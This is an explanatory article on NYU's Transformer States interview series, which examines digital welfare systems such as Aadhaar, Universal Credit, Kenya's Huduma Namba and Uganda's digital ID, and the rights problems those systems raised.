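# Transformer States: NYU's interview series on digital government and human rights

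## What the series was and where it came from

Transformer States was a series of public online interviews and blog posts about what happens to people's rights when governments move their services onto digital systems. The Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project at New York University's (NYU) Center for Human Rights and Global Justice produced the series, and the interviews ran from September 2020 to November 2023. Typically, two hosts questioned a guest for about an hour on a single system or policy. Most of the systems concerned who gets money or services from the state, such as a benefit, an identity number people need to claim benefits, a payment card, or a formula for ranking the poor. A few interviews covered less closely related subjects, such as border surveillance in Europe and a draft law on artificial intelligence in Brazil.

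### Choosing whom to pay

A digital welfare state is a social protection system that uses digital data and technology to identify people, decide what they are entitled to, pay them or detect fraud. Social protection covers pensions, unemployment and disability benefits, child grants, food rations and emergency cash. Identification is often the first step. A digital ID is a government register that gives each person a unique number, often tied to fingerprints, iris scans or a photograph. If a welfare office requires that number, people without one may be unable to claim benefits.

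Three human rights recur in the interviews: social security, privacy and equality. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to social security, so people in the states that have joined it have a legal claim to benefits. Privacy is at issue because welfare offices need a good deal of information about claimants, and linked databases give them access to far more. Equality is at issue when a system works worse for some groups than for others (fingerprint readers often fail on the worn hands of manual labourers) or when officials use it only in poor districts.

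Much of the argument is about how a state chooses whom to help. The simplest method is a means test, which grants a benefit only to people whose income or wealth is below a limit. This requires reliable income figures, which governments lack where many people work for cash. A government may then use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from things that are easier to observe. A family with a car and a large electricity bill is rated less poor than a family with neither, whatever each earned last month. Statisticians usually start with a survey that measured income or spending directly, fit a formula that predicts it from the observable items, and apply the formula to every applicant. Some governments then rank the applicants and pay only those below a cut-off. The World Bank has long recommended targeting aid at the poorest, as the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's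 *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?* recounts, and has increasingly paid for the software to do it.

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, expressed as a number, of how likely an outcome such as fraud or harm to a child is for a particular person. If children with a certain kind of family record came to harm in the past, a child with a similar record gets a high score today. An official who acts on the score visits one family, even though the score is based on what happened to a group of similar people.

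All of these methods produce errors. An exclusion error means refusing or missing someone who is entitled to help or needs it, like a woman of 83 who gets no pension because a clerk typed the wrong birth year into the register. An inclusion error means paying someone outside the group the programme is for, like a landlord who draws a grant for the destitute because his rents appear in no database. With a given formula, a stricter cut-off stops more landlords but also drops more poor families. Better data can reduce both errors. There is disagreement over whether exclusion errors include people who are in need but not entitled, such as refugees when a scheme admits only citizens. A government that checks its own formula will normally count the mistakes made within the rules, while some of the guests also counted the people in need whom the rules themselves shut out.

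### From a UN post to an interview series

The project grew out of work for the United Nations. Philip Alston, a law professor at NYU, was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights from June 2014 to April 2020, an independent expert who reports on how governments treat people in poverty. Christiaan van Veen advised him. In October 2019 Alston presented a report on digital welfare states to the UN General Assembly. He argued that governments were introducing digital systems in the name of efficiency while they cut welfare budgets, narrowed eligibility and imposed harsher conditions, and he warned of a "digital welfare dystopia". He wanted governments to ask first how the technology could raise the living standards of the worst off, and did not call for them to abandon it.

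Van Veen set up the NYU project in the same year. In OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, he wrote that it aimed to do original research on how digital technology was changing social protection around the world and to draw public attention to the findings. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice now uses words from Alston's report to describe the project's subject as technology that served to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target, and punish". The project's early work included helping Alston prepare a brief against SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that a court stopped in February 2020.

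Van Veen wrote an essay for the series, "Fearing the future without romanticizing the past", about the role that human rights law and lawyers could play in the digital welfare state. The title sums up the project's outlook fairly well, since the project combined alarm at where digital welfare was going with little nostalgia for what came before. The same outlook appears in the interview recaps. The first, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *User-friendly Digital Government?*, acknowledges that Britain's older benefit system would probably have been overwhelmed by the claims of spring 2020, and the one on Kenya traces the country's digital ID back to colonial passes for black men. Van Veen also gave a talk under the essay's title in April 2021, which NYU Law (2021) announced as a discussion of social rights, international law and the rise of the "Transformer State". That phrase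 explains the name of the series, which refers to the transformation of the state.

On 23 July 2020, before the interviews began, the project held a trial run of sorts, an online discussion of "techno-racism". Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer and political analyst, defined the term as the use of technology to lock in race-based differences in power. The other speakers were Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on racism, and Mutale Nkonde, who headed the organisation AI for the People. The speakers brought up the Dutch fraud system and the digital ID systems of Kenya and India. The series later devoted an interview to each of the three, with Nyabola as the guest on Kenya.

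The speakers also disagreed about whether human rights law was useful in this area. Achiume said that UN debates on technology focused on privacy and free expression and rarely on equality, and that a report Alston had prepared with the project was one of the few exceptions. She and Nkonde were wary of the UN system itself, where European states and Australia had just weakened a resolution on police racism and blocked an inquiry into the United States. Nyabola shared the worry but saw three practical uses for human rights, according to the Center's account. People can seek redress through human rights bodies outside their own country's courts, and they can use the language of rights to explain a local complaint to an international audience. Because that language has changed little since the 1940s, campaigners can also use it to document the same failure over decades.

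That debate carried over into the four questions behind the series, listed on the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Transformer States* page. What do governments promise that going digital will achieve? Which political ideas and motives drive the change, and who is pushing for it and building it? What harm has it already done to human rights, and what further harm should people expect? What should human rights groups, governments, legislators, courts and others in civil society do so that digital government delivers what was promised and protects everyone's rights? The last question assumes that digital government can deliver what was promised, which not every guest believed.

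### The interviews and the people who ran them

Anyone could register for an interview and put questions to the guest. For the interview on India, NYU Law's *For Welfare or For Profit* (2021) invited people to email questions beforehand and promised time for more on the day. Afterwards the project published a captioned recording and, for most episodes, a written recap, often with a transcript and a reading list. Adelmant, one of the hosts, wrote at least five of the thirteen recaps, and law students wrote at least six. The recaps are the easiest introduction to the series, but they need some care as evidence. They are the organisers' own summaries, and a reader cannot always tell the guest's views from the writer's.

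The Center also lists fifteen separate posts by practitioners and scholars, on subjects ranging from GPS trackers for Uganda's motorcycle taxis to Britain's failed Verify identity scheme. In one, a former World Bank consultant argued that the Bank was wrong to treat India's digital ID as a model.

Van Veen and Victoria Adelmant hosted the first six interviews together and several of the later ones. Katelyn Cioffi joined Adelmant for Uganda, as Adelmant writes in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Social rights disrupted*, and again for Jordan. Ngozi Nwanta joined van Veen for the interview on Europe's borders. Van Veen led the project from 2019 and still had the title of director in June 2021. Adelmant succeeded him and stayed until 2025. (The Center's website calls her director even under posts from 2020, most likely because someone updated the author notes later.)

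| No. | Date | Place | System or policy | Guest | Guest's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 Sept 2020 | United Kingdom | Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit | Richard Pope | Former member of the Government Digital Service's founding team |
| 2 | 28 Oct 2020 | Kenya | Huduma Namba digital ID | Nanjala Nyabola | Writer, political analyst and activist |
| 3 | 23 Nov 2020 | Australia | Cashless Debit Card for benefits | Eve Vincent | Senior lecturer in anthropology, Macquarie University |
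| 4 | 27 Jan 2021 | India | Aadhaar digital ID | Usha Ramanathan | Human rights activist and expert on law and poverty |
| 5 | 24 Feb 2021 | South Africa | Payment of social grants by a private company | Lynette Maart | National director, The Black Sash |
| 6 | 31 Mar 2021 | China | Social Credit | Chenchen Zhang | Assistant professor, Queen's University Belfast |
| 7 | 29 Sept 2021 | Uganda | National digital ID as a condition for services | Salima Namusobya | Executive director, Initiative for Social and Economic Rights |
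| 8 | 27 Oct 2021 | European Union | Border and migration technology | Petra Molnar | Author of the report *Technological Testing Grounds* |
| 9 | 24 Nov 2021 | Colombia | Ingreso Solidario pandemic payments | Joan López | Researcher, Global Data Justice Initiative and Fundación Karisma |
| 10 | 23 Feb 2022 | Singapore | "Smart city" surveillance | Monamie Bhadra Haines | Academic researcher |
| 11 | 30 Mar 2022 | Chile | Childhood Alert System, a risk score | Paz Peña | Human rights expert and activist |
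| 12 | 9 June 2022 | Netherlands | SyRI and the childcare benefit scandal | Merel Koning (as first announced) | Senior adviser, Amnesty International |
| 13 | Between June 2022 and May 2023 | Sweden | Cashless payment | Unconfirmed | Probably a researcher at Lund University |
| 14 | 25 May 2023 | Brazil | Draft law on artificial intelligence | Mariana Valente | Professor; member of the Senate's Commission of Jurists |
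| 15 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 16 | 28 Nov 2023 | Jordan | Takaful, a cash programme that ranks applicants by poverty | Hiba Zayadin | Senior researcher, Human Rights Watch |

The Dutch and Swedish rows are the least certain, because the Center's list has no recap for either. NYU Law's *How Runaway Algorithms Brought Down the Dutch Government* (2022) announced the Dutch interview for 27 April 2022 with Koning as speaker, while Just Tech's *How Runaway Algorithms Brought Down the Dutch Government* (2022) gives the date as 9 June and lists no speaker. The interview appears to have been postponed, and it is unclear whether Koning was available on the new date. The Swedish guest is a guess based on a Lund University list of activities, which includes a researcher's invited talk with the same title as the episode.

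The website lists fifteen interviews, yet the Center calls the last of them the sixteenth. Chile was the eleventh and Brazil the fourteenth, with the Dutch and Swedish interviews between them, so the missing number is fifteen, which falls between late May and late November 2023. One event fits those dates. On 21 June 2023 the project held a discussion of court cases against digital ID in Uganda, Mexico, Serbia and Kenya. NYU Law's *Contesting the Foundations of Digital Public Infrastructure* (2023) announced it with Nyabola as keynote speaker. But it was a panel with four other speakers, and neither the announcement nor the explainer that the project published that August mentions Transformer States. The Center may have counted the panel anyway, or it may just as easily have miscounted.

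### Whose view the series gives

Most of the guests were researchers or advocates. Pope was the only former government technologist. According to NYU Law's *User-Friendly Digital Government?* (2020), he managed the first version of GOV.UK, the British government's website, and co-wrote the standard that the government's digital services must meet. Valente was the only guest who had helped draft a law. None of the named guests was running one of the systems for a government or a supplier at the time, and people who lived on the benefits appear mainly through the guests' research and stories.

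Several guests were also parties to the disputes they described. Maart's organisation had campaigned against deductions from South African grants under the slogan "Hands off Our Grants", as the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Locked In!* recounts. Namusobya's organisation had written a report on Uganda's digital ID with the NYU project, so the hosts were interviewing a research partner. Their involvement gave the guests close knowledge of how the systems failed, down to particular pensioners and fingerprint readers, but the audience mostly heard officials' reasons from their critics.

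The project openly presents its interviews as "varied and indicative cases of the problems which can arise" when governments digitise in certain ways. By early 2021 the language was blunter, and the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Putting Profit Before Welfare* describes the "tensions and deceits" beneath governments' efforts to digitise welfare. The fifteen interviews are useful for learning how digital welfare systems come to fail and whom the failures hurt, but they cannot show how often such systems fail, because the cases were chosen for their problems.

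### After the last interview

The project continued for a while after the Jordan interview, and in July 2024 it published the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Seizing the opportunity to improve Uganda's national digital ID system* (2024), which made five recommendations to a government about to replace millions of expiring cards. The Center's main technology initiative is now COMPASS (Commons on Machines, Policy, Automation, and Society), which covers the law, ethics and policy of AI, including its economic, cultural, ecological and existential effects. Welfare is at most one part of it. The Center describes the older project in the past tense but gives no closing date, so the project probably wound down without a formal end. Its recordings and recaps are still publicly available on the website.

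## Benefits, identity numbers and payment cards: September 2020 to March 2021

### Universal Credit in the United Kingdom

The series opened with Universal Credit, a UK benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. About eight million people now receive it, and they claim through an online account. Every month the Department for Work and Pensions takes their earnings from the payroll reports that employers already send to the tax authority, combines them with details such as rent, children and health, and calculates a new payment. When the UK locked down in March 2020, the department processed almost a million new claims in two weeks, while some New Yorkers had to apply for unemployment benefit by fax.

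Yet half of claimants could not claim online without help, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, and people abandoned hundreds of thousands of claims a year. The department released that last figure only after a tribunal ordered it to. Both can be true, since many of those who lost work that March were probably more used to online forms than the typical claimant. The department's 2012 digital strategy had assumed that most claimants were already online. But eight years later, around the time of the interview, only half of adults with household incomes between £6,000 and £10,000 had an internet connection.

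Richard Pope agreed that the government had been too optimistic, but he did not blame technology alone for the abandoned claims. Some people may have lacked digital skills, while others may have found a job halfway through, been put off by the number of questions or learned that the first payment was five weeks away. He mainly argued that design cannot remove complexity that policy creates. If ministers want a benefit that responds to every change in a household's life, claimants will have to supply a lot of information, however clear the screens are.

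Monthly recalculation is an example of what he meant. Take a single mother who rents her home, takes home £1,200 a month and would get £1,400 in benefit if she earned nothing. At 2026–27 rates, the first £427 of her pay doesn't reduce her benefit, and each further pound reduces it by 55 pence, so she normally gets £975 a month. Her employer pays her on the first of the month, but 1 August 2026 was a Saturday, so her August wage arrived on Friday 31 July. If her assessment period (the month over which the department counts income) is the calendar month, July contains £2,400 of pay and her benefit for that month drops to £315. August contains no pay, so she gets the full £1,400. She loses £235 over the two months because she could use the £427 allowance only once, and she also has to budget around one very small payment.

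Four single mothers with this problem took the government to court, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the department's approach irrational. Since November 2020 officials have been able to move one of two monthly wages into a neighbouring period, which would restore the mother's £235. The change does not help workers on four-weekly pay, who still have two paydays in one period about once a year.

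Pope himself pointed out limits to his distinction between policy and design. The online account did not tell people about free prescriptions or dental care they might qualify for, though adding this information would not have required a change in the law. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, had found other faults in the screens. Pope wanted departments to share data and collect it directly from organisations, which would spare claimants many forms, and he wanted much more openness about how the services work. The payroll feed already shares data in this way. It saves most employees from reporting their wages every month, but it also caused the two-paydays problem.

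### Huduma Namba in Kenya

Nanjala Nyabola's interview was about proving who you are, an earlier step in getting help from the state. In 2018, the Kenyan government announced Huduma Namba, a scheme that would give every citizen and resident a unique number and a biometric card. A master database would become the "single source of truth" about them. The scheme was broader than its predecessors, the 1915 colonial pass system for black men and the national ID that followed independence, which left out women until 1978.

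But people had to show existing identity papers to get the new card, and some Kenyans had trouble getting those papers. Applicants from border communities, many of them ethnically Somali or Maasai, had to return to their father's village, where the local chief would vet their membership of the community. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice recounts that some ethnic Somalis had given up and registered as refugees to get services. Nyabola argued that if the new number depended on old papers, it would exclude the same people. She also objected that the government had used threats to make people register and had published no cost-benefit analysis, in a country that entered the pandemic with 518 intensive-care beds.

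Kenya's High Court ruled in January 2020 that the Huduma Namba scheme could not go ahead without proper safeguards for privacy and personal data. The government issued regulations and continued with it. In October 2021 the court found the rollout of the cards unlawful because officials had not first assessed the risks to personal data. A new government dropped Huduma Namba and in 2023 introduced a successor, Maisha Namba, which was also challenged in court. The rulings mainly concerned data protection, and vetting continued after them. President William Ruto did not announce an end to the special vetting of border communities until February 2025.

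### The Cashless Debit Card in Australia

The Australian government used the Cashless Debit Card to control how people spent their benefits. The card held 80% of a person's benefit, which they could not withdraw as cash or spend on alcohol or gambling. An earlier card, the BasicsCard, had restricted half of people's benefits in Indigenous communities in the Northern Territory, after a 2007 report on child sexual abuse named alcohol and gambling among the causes. The first trials of the new card also targeted remote areas with large Indigenous populations.

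Eve Vincent had interviewed people in one of them, Ceduna in South Australia. Some liked the card because its fortnightly cycle and its app helped them budget. Many praised the helpline of Indue, the company that ran the card. Others described the humiliation of having a payment fail for no clear reason and putting their shopping back on the shelves while people they knew watched. Aboriginal cardholders compared the scheme with the years when the authorities controlled their wages, a period they called the "time before rights".

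Many cardholders were also angry about the cost. The recap gives the cost as A$10,000 per participant per year, but that estimate dates from the small early trials and is probably too high for the later, larger scheme. Official evaluations never established whether the spending achieved much. In an early evaluation, many participants reported drinking and gambling less, but they may have given the answers they thought officials wanted. A later evaluation by the University of Adelaide could not separate the card's effect from that of other policies. The national audit office concluded in 2018 and again in 2022 that the responsible department had not shown that the card worked.

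Parliament voted in September 2022 to abolish the card, and it ended the following March. Compulsory control of benefit spending continued, however. In the Northern Territory, where such control had started, people moved to a newer card, the SmartCard, which restricts half of most people's benefits, as the BasicsCard had.

### Aadhaar in India

Aadhaar, the subject of Usha Ramanathan's interview in January 2021, is the world's largest biometric identity system. To enrol, a person gives fingerprints, iris scans, a photograph, and their name, date of birth and address. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) compares the biometrics with those already on file to prevent anyone from enrolling twice, then issues a 12-digit number.

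Biometric authentication, which means checking that someone is who they say by matching a body measurement to a stored record, happens later and much more often. At a ration shop, a customer gives the number and presses a finger on a reader. The system compares the print with the one record stored under that number and answers yes or no. An iris scan or a passcode sent by phone can sometimes replace the finger. Manual and farm work wear down the ridges of the skin, and heat and humidity make readings worse, so fingerprints fail most often for people who are likely to need rations. UIDAI's own success rate for fingerprint checks in 2020–21 was only about 75%. (Far fewer than a quarter of customers would have gone home empty-handed, since people can try again.)

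Ramanathan argued that the system shifted work and risk onto the poor. People had to correct errors in their own records, often at a cost they could not easily bear. A supposedly voluntary number had become compulsory for anyone who depended on the state. She also claimed that welfare was a "marketing strategy" for a project whose real purpose was private profit. Banks and technology firms would gain a huge market of customers whose identity they could check cheaply.

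There is good evidence that companies profited from Aadhaar. The Caravan's *The New Oil* traces former UIDAI staff into firms that built businesses on it. In 2017 UIDAI suspended the telecoms company Airtel from making Aadhaar checks because its agents had used fingerprints that customers gave for SIM cards to open bank accounts without telling them. Cooking-gas subsidies worth about 1.9 billion rupees went into more than three million of these accounts (Banerjee 2026, *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*). None of this shows that profit was the purpose from the start. There was a serious welfare case for Aadhaar, and officials may have believed in it while also welcoming the business.

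One part of that case was weak because the interview recap misreads a figure. The government had promoted Aadhaar as a way to give papers to people who had none, and the recap counters that less than 0.03% of residents lacked formal identification. In 2015, UIDAI disclosed that it had issued 219,000 of its 835 million numbers through "introducers", who vouch for people without documents, according to Governance Now's *UID's identity crisis* (2015). That is 0.026% of the people who had enrolled, and it leaves out anyone without papers who never managed to enrol. The figure does show that Aadhaar had mostly given another number to people who already had identity documents, at least two each according to The Wire's *'Most Aadhar Cards Issued to Those Who Already Have IDs'*.

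### Testing whether fingerprint checks exclude people

The stronger argument for biometrics was that they would stop officials and shopkeepers from stealing money and food meant for the poor. Three economists tested this in two Indian states and got very different results.

For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the government of Andhra Pradesh as it introduced biometric smartcards for paying pensions and public works wages. They randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, got the cards. After two years the cards covered about half of payments. Public works employees collected their wages roughly six to ten days sooner, and each collection took 22 minutes less. Their households' earnings from the programme rose by 24% while government spending on it did not change, which implies less leakage, the share of funds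 that never reaches its intended recipients. The economists estimated that leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. They found no loss of access, and at least nine in ten people who had used the cards preferred them.

Defenders of Aadhaar often cite this result, but the smartcards ran on a separate state database, in a project that began in 2006, three years before Aadhaar existed. The project also moved payment closer to people's villages. That change seems to have made payments faster, since recipients without cards in the same villages got them faster too. Biometrics seem to explain the fall in theft.

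The experiment in Jharkhand tested Aadhaar itself, in the shops that sell subsidised grain. The state introduced compulsory fingerprint checks earlier in 87 randomly chosen subdistricts of the 132 in the study. About a fifth of the grain was already going missing, and the checks alone did not reduce that share. They did take up people's time and keep some from getting their rations. Fingerprint checks can stop dealers from inventing customers, but Jharkhand had few invented customers. Dealers more often gave customers less grain than they were owed, which a fingerprint reader cannot detect.

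In July 2017 the state began using the digital records to decide how much grain each dealer would get. If the records showed that a dealer had 50 kilograms left over, the state sent 50 kilograms less the next month. The idea was sound, but the state deducted stock that had built up in the records over many months, much of which dealers no longer had. Many dealers passed the shortage on to their customers. In the first month an additional 1.6 million people received nothing, and the state suspended the policy within four months.

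Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, conclude that the reforms reduced corruption but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point. The economist Drèze disputed the reduction in corruption in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, written with several colleagues before that version appeared. He noted that the fall in leakage came entirely from the months when the state was withholding grain, which he described as a recovery of past losses. The evidence for the fall was also a before-and-after comparison, without the random assignment that made the rest of the study convincing. His criticism seems right about the fingerprint checks. It is unknown whether the stock rule could have worked if the state had started every dealer from zero.

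Both sides agree that people lost food they were entitled to. Jharkhand had also cancelled many ration cards, saying they belonged to "ghosts", but the same economists found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, The Wire reported. Ramanathan's claim about exclusion therefore holds up well for Aadhaar in Jharkhand, but the smartcards in Andhra Pradesh show that biometrics do not always exclude people. A likely reason is that Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card, whereas Jharkhand made the check compulsory.

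Many users are also satisfied with Aadhaar. In a 2019 survey of more than 16,000 people, cited by the UCLA Anderson Review, four in five beneficiaries said it had made the main support programmes more reliable, though a figure like that can hide considerable harm to the rest.

### Aadhaar as a model for other countries

The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ) wrote about India again in 2022, in a report on the World Bank's promotion of digital ID and, a month later, in a post by an economist who had advised the Bank. The post, *The Aadhaar Mirage*, argued that other countries could not repeat India's success at enrolment. India accepted any of 106 documents as proof of identity, age or address, and its officials already registered or verified 900 million voters every five years. Aadhaar reportedly cost $1.60 per person, while the economist had found costs five to ten times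 higher in many African countries. The post recommended building on registers of births and deaths instead. Aadhaar had no reliable way to remove people who had died, who numbered some 80 million in a decade.

India's national auditor, the CAG, supports part of this. It found that UIDAI had issued Aadhaar numbers to different residents with the same biometric data and had accepted faulty biometrics and documents. Moneylife's *Aadhaar Is a Flawed, Risky Model for Digital ID* (2025) reported that in December 2025 more than 50 Indian organisations warned other governments against the model.

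Within India, the Aadhaar number has become harder to avoid. By July 2026 the government had linked 99.7% of ration cards to it (Kashmir Life, *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*). In September the government announced that it would disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards and give holders three months to verify their eligibility electronically (Hindustan Times, *Centre to disable 15.8 million 'inactive' ration cards from October*, 2026). Biometric checks for subsidised cooking gas were due to start on 1 October, and Burt questioned how voluntary the system remained (*Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, 2026).

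Policy then shifted away from requiring Aadhaar. A notification from the social justice ministry that month allowed people to receive scheme benefits without it, according to Patrika's Hindi newspaper report *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026). On 30 October another minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, said that Aadhaar was too easy to obtain and would no longer be the basis for government schemes. He proposed using biometrics with the voter ID number, and after protests explained that voter ID would be an addition to Aadhaar. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) noted that the government had issued no formal order by 16 November. By then, officials had removed about 130 million names from the electoral rolls in a contested revision, so if benefits depended on voter ID, a person could lose both a vote and a pension through the same error.

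### Grant payments in South Africa

Lynette Maart's interview showed private profit from welfare more directly. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) pays grants to about 18 million people, many of them far from a bank. In 2012 it gave Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), owned by the technology group Net1, the exclusive contract to deliver the grants. The company's smartcards stored fingerprints on a chip and worked without internet or electricity. It had 10,000 paypoints, and no recipient had to travel more than five kilometres to reach one.

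Suppose a pensioner was due 1,500 rand. SASSA sent the money to CPS, which credited it to an account in her name at Grindrod Bank, one of 10 million opened for the purpose. Other Net1 companies had sold her a loan and mobile airtime, and they took their instalments as soon as the grant arrived, say 300 rand for the loan and 50 for the airtime. By the time she put her card and finger to the reader, 1,150 rand was left. The lender bore almost no risk, since the state supplied the borrower's income every month and the lender's sister company controlled the payment. Maart described a pensioner, Ma Grace, whose records showed that she had bought airtime although she owned no phone, and who would have needed airtime to call the helpline and complain.

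Net1 could reply that CPS had reached people whom the state and the banks had not, and that adults may borrow against their income. In 2017 a High Court accepted the argument by Net1's companies that the grant regulations did not bar deductions from a recipient's bank account. That defence applies to loans that recipients chose and understood, but it does not justify what happened to Ma Grace. The Black Sash, Maart's organisation, had also found many deductions that recipients never authorised.

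SASSA could not simply change supplier. The interview described a case of vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that has become too costly or risky to replace, and the dependence had three parts:

- **Oversight.** The same CPS worker might hand out grants, take complaints on SASSA's behalf and sell loans.
- **Regulation.** CPS paid recipients outside the national payment system, so banking regulators could not see the deductions.
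- **Delivery.** SASSA had no means of its own to reach the people it was supposed to pay.

The Constitutional Court had found in 2013 that SASSA awarded the contract unlawfully. It let CPS continue while the state prepared a replacement, because stopping the contract at once would have left millions of people without food money. In March 2017 the state still had no replacement, and the judges extended the unlawful arrangement for another year. Net1's former chief executive, Serge Belamant, boasted that SASSA would need to "use pigeons" without his company.

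SASSA finally moved grant payments to the state-owned Post Office in 2018. The number of paypoints fell from 10,000 to 1,740, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. The drop somewhat overstates the loss, because the new cards also worked at cash machines and shop tills, but Maart pointed out that rural recipients now paid for transport and bank fees to get their money. CPS went into liquidation in 2020. Postbank, which the state separated from the Post Office, took over the payments. In September 2023, a fault in its systems delayed grants for hundreds of thousands of people. Recipients can now choose a commercial bank instead. Net1, now called Lesaka, is one of the firms competing for their accounts and lending to them.

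### Social credit in China

In March 2021, Chenchen Zhang explained that China's "social credit" was a loose name for many separate schemes run by ministries, courts, railways and cities. Most of these schemes kept lists of people or companies that had broken rules. The government did not give every citizen a single score based on everything they did, as many people outside China believed. Outsiders also often confused the government's programme with commercial products such as Alipay's Sesame Credit, which were private and voluntary.

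Some of the lists carried serious penalties. Other agencies might refuse licences and contracts to a company that failed to pay migrant workers. The courts published the names of people who had defaulted on judgments and barred them from planes and high-speed trains, and anyone caught smoking on a high-speed train could be banned from taking one for six months. About a dozen cities were testing scores for residents, but few people had signed up and the rewards were minor. Smaller cities tended to run the more intrusive schemes, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, while Shanghai had set legal limits on its own scheme.

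Other countries also have name-and-shame lists. The US Department of Labor, for example, publishes the names of firms that violate labour law. Zhang was concerned about what China's lists enforced. Where people can face arrest for protesting about working conditions, a tool that "merely" makes the law more effective also makes repression more effective. An app that scores employers on whether they pay wages does not change the residence rules that deny migrant workers equal access to social services.

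Zhang thought a national citizen score unlikely, and later rules support that view. In 2019 the central government had already told cities to use personal scores only for rewards and never to restrict basic services. Guidance from December 2020 required a legal basis for blacklists and penalties, and a year later the government issued national catalogues of the data that agencies could collect and the punishments they could impose. A draft law followed in November 2022, and further central guidelines in March 2025. These measures limited what local officials could invent but left the court blacklist and the sharing of penalties between agencies in place.

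## Scoring, surveillance and the work of rights groups: September 2021 to March 2022

### Uganda's pension for people over 80

The interviews resumed in September 2021 with Salima Namusobya, who discussed Uganda's national digital ID, known there as Ndaga Muntu. The government launched it in 2014 as a central register of names, birthdates, fingerprints and photographs, with a number and a card for every adult. As with Aadhaar, people came to need it for many other things, including SIM cards, bank accounts, public health care and a small state pension. The army had long wanted such a register. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues, 2021) quotes the general who took charge of the ID project calling it an addition to "our arsenal of security weapons". Namusobya's organisation wrote the report with the NYU project and the Ugandan digital rights group Unwanted Witness.

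The pension, the Senior Citizens' Grant, pays 25,000 shillings (about $7) a month to people aged 80 and over. During a pilot from 2010 to 2015, officials compiled lists of older residents and checked them at village meetings. If someone had no papers, the local council chair worked out their age from well-known events they remembered. That took a lot of staff, so when the scheme expanded, the ministry turned to the national register. At first it kept half the places for the oldest residents because it assumed many had never registered. It later dropped that precaution and relied on the register alone.

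Older people could now miss out on their pension at several points. As in India, scanners often could not read worn fingerprints, so some people never got onto the register. Others were registered with the wrong age, since few older Ugandans have a birth certificate. Those with a correct record still had to appear on the list that the ID authority sent to the pension office, and then travel to a payment point where staff checked their card, face and fingerprints.

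Okye, a blind man from eastern Uganda, had a voter card that gave his birth year as 1933 and a national ID that gave it as 1942. According to the ID, he would not reach pension age until 2022, when he was really about 89. Correcting the record would have cost him at least 50,000 shillings in fees, equal to two months' pension, plus transport.

Cioffi and colleagues estimated that at least 50,000 people over 80 were missing out because of problems like these. The figure came from several unnamed senior sources, who shared a preliminary total from local officials' ongoing count of older people with faulty IDs or none. The researchers compared it with a projection of 197,700 Ugandans over 80, of which it is about a quarter. The figure is rough, and the report is inconsistent about whom it covers. One passage applies it to everyone with a faulty ID or no ID, while another applies it only to those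 with faulty IDs and wrongly calls it half of the age group.

Later evidence suggests the problem was about that large. By October 2026 the ministry had received 43,000 complaints from people who said they were old enough but whose cards showed a different age, according to allAfrica's *43,000 Elderly Ugandans Locked Out of Sage Benefits Over National ID Errors* (2026). Steven Kasaija, who runs the programme, said many people did not know their birthdates when they first registered and gave ages that were far too low. He described a woman whose card gave her age as 70 although her son was 80.

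About 318,000 of Uganda's 2.4 million older people were receiving the grant at that point. The 2.4 million seems to include everyone over 60, so the age limit and the budget exclude far more people than the register does. Some members of parliament want to lower the qualifying age to between 60 and 65, which would help many of those whose cards understate their age by ten years.

### How a Ugandan rights group changed its methods

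Namusobya directed the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER), which worked on health, education and social protection and had not worked on technology before. While monitoring the pension, its staff kept meeting people who were plainly over 80 but received nothing. Digital ID then became one of ISER's main subjects, and the work required methods it had avoided or rarely used.

ISER normally went to court only as a last resort. But when the government announced in March 2021 that people would need the national ID to get a Covid-19 vaccine, ISER and Unwanted Witness immediately asked a court to stop the policy, arguing that it would exclude millions. The government then reversed it. A long report would have come too late, though the lawsuit drew on research the two groups had already done.

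ISER also began listing people who had no ID, giving them legal help and guiding them through enrolment, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Pilots, Pushbacks, and the Panopticon*. Someone aged 88 can hardly wait for the law to change, but this work is awkward for a group that opposes the ID requirement, because every person it enrols makes the requirement a little easier for the government to defend.

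Namusobya emphasised evidence above all. "Without evidence, you can make as much noise as you like," she said, and nothing will change. For the joint report, researchers spoke to 459 people in six districts, including 263 women and older people and 162 health workers and administrators. At one health centre they met a pregnant woman who was bleeding. Staff had refused to treat her without her ID. About 71% of the workers they surveyed in public health facilities said patients had to show ID, compared with 30% in private facilities. The researchers had sought out people with ID problems, so the interviews are better evidence of how exclusion happens than of how common it is.

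The work was slow and repetitive. Each ministry linked its own services to the register, and ISER had to explain the same risks to each of them, often against glowing reports from the World Bank. Security justifications were even harder to argue against. Dorothy Mukasa of Unwanted Witness wrote a post for the project about a government plan, made after an assassination attempt on a minister, to put GPS trackers on every vehicle. Drivers would pay a Russian firm about $6 a year for the tracking.

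### The court case and the new cards

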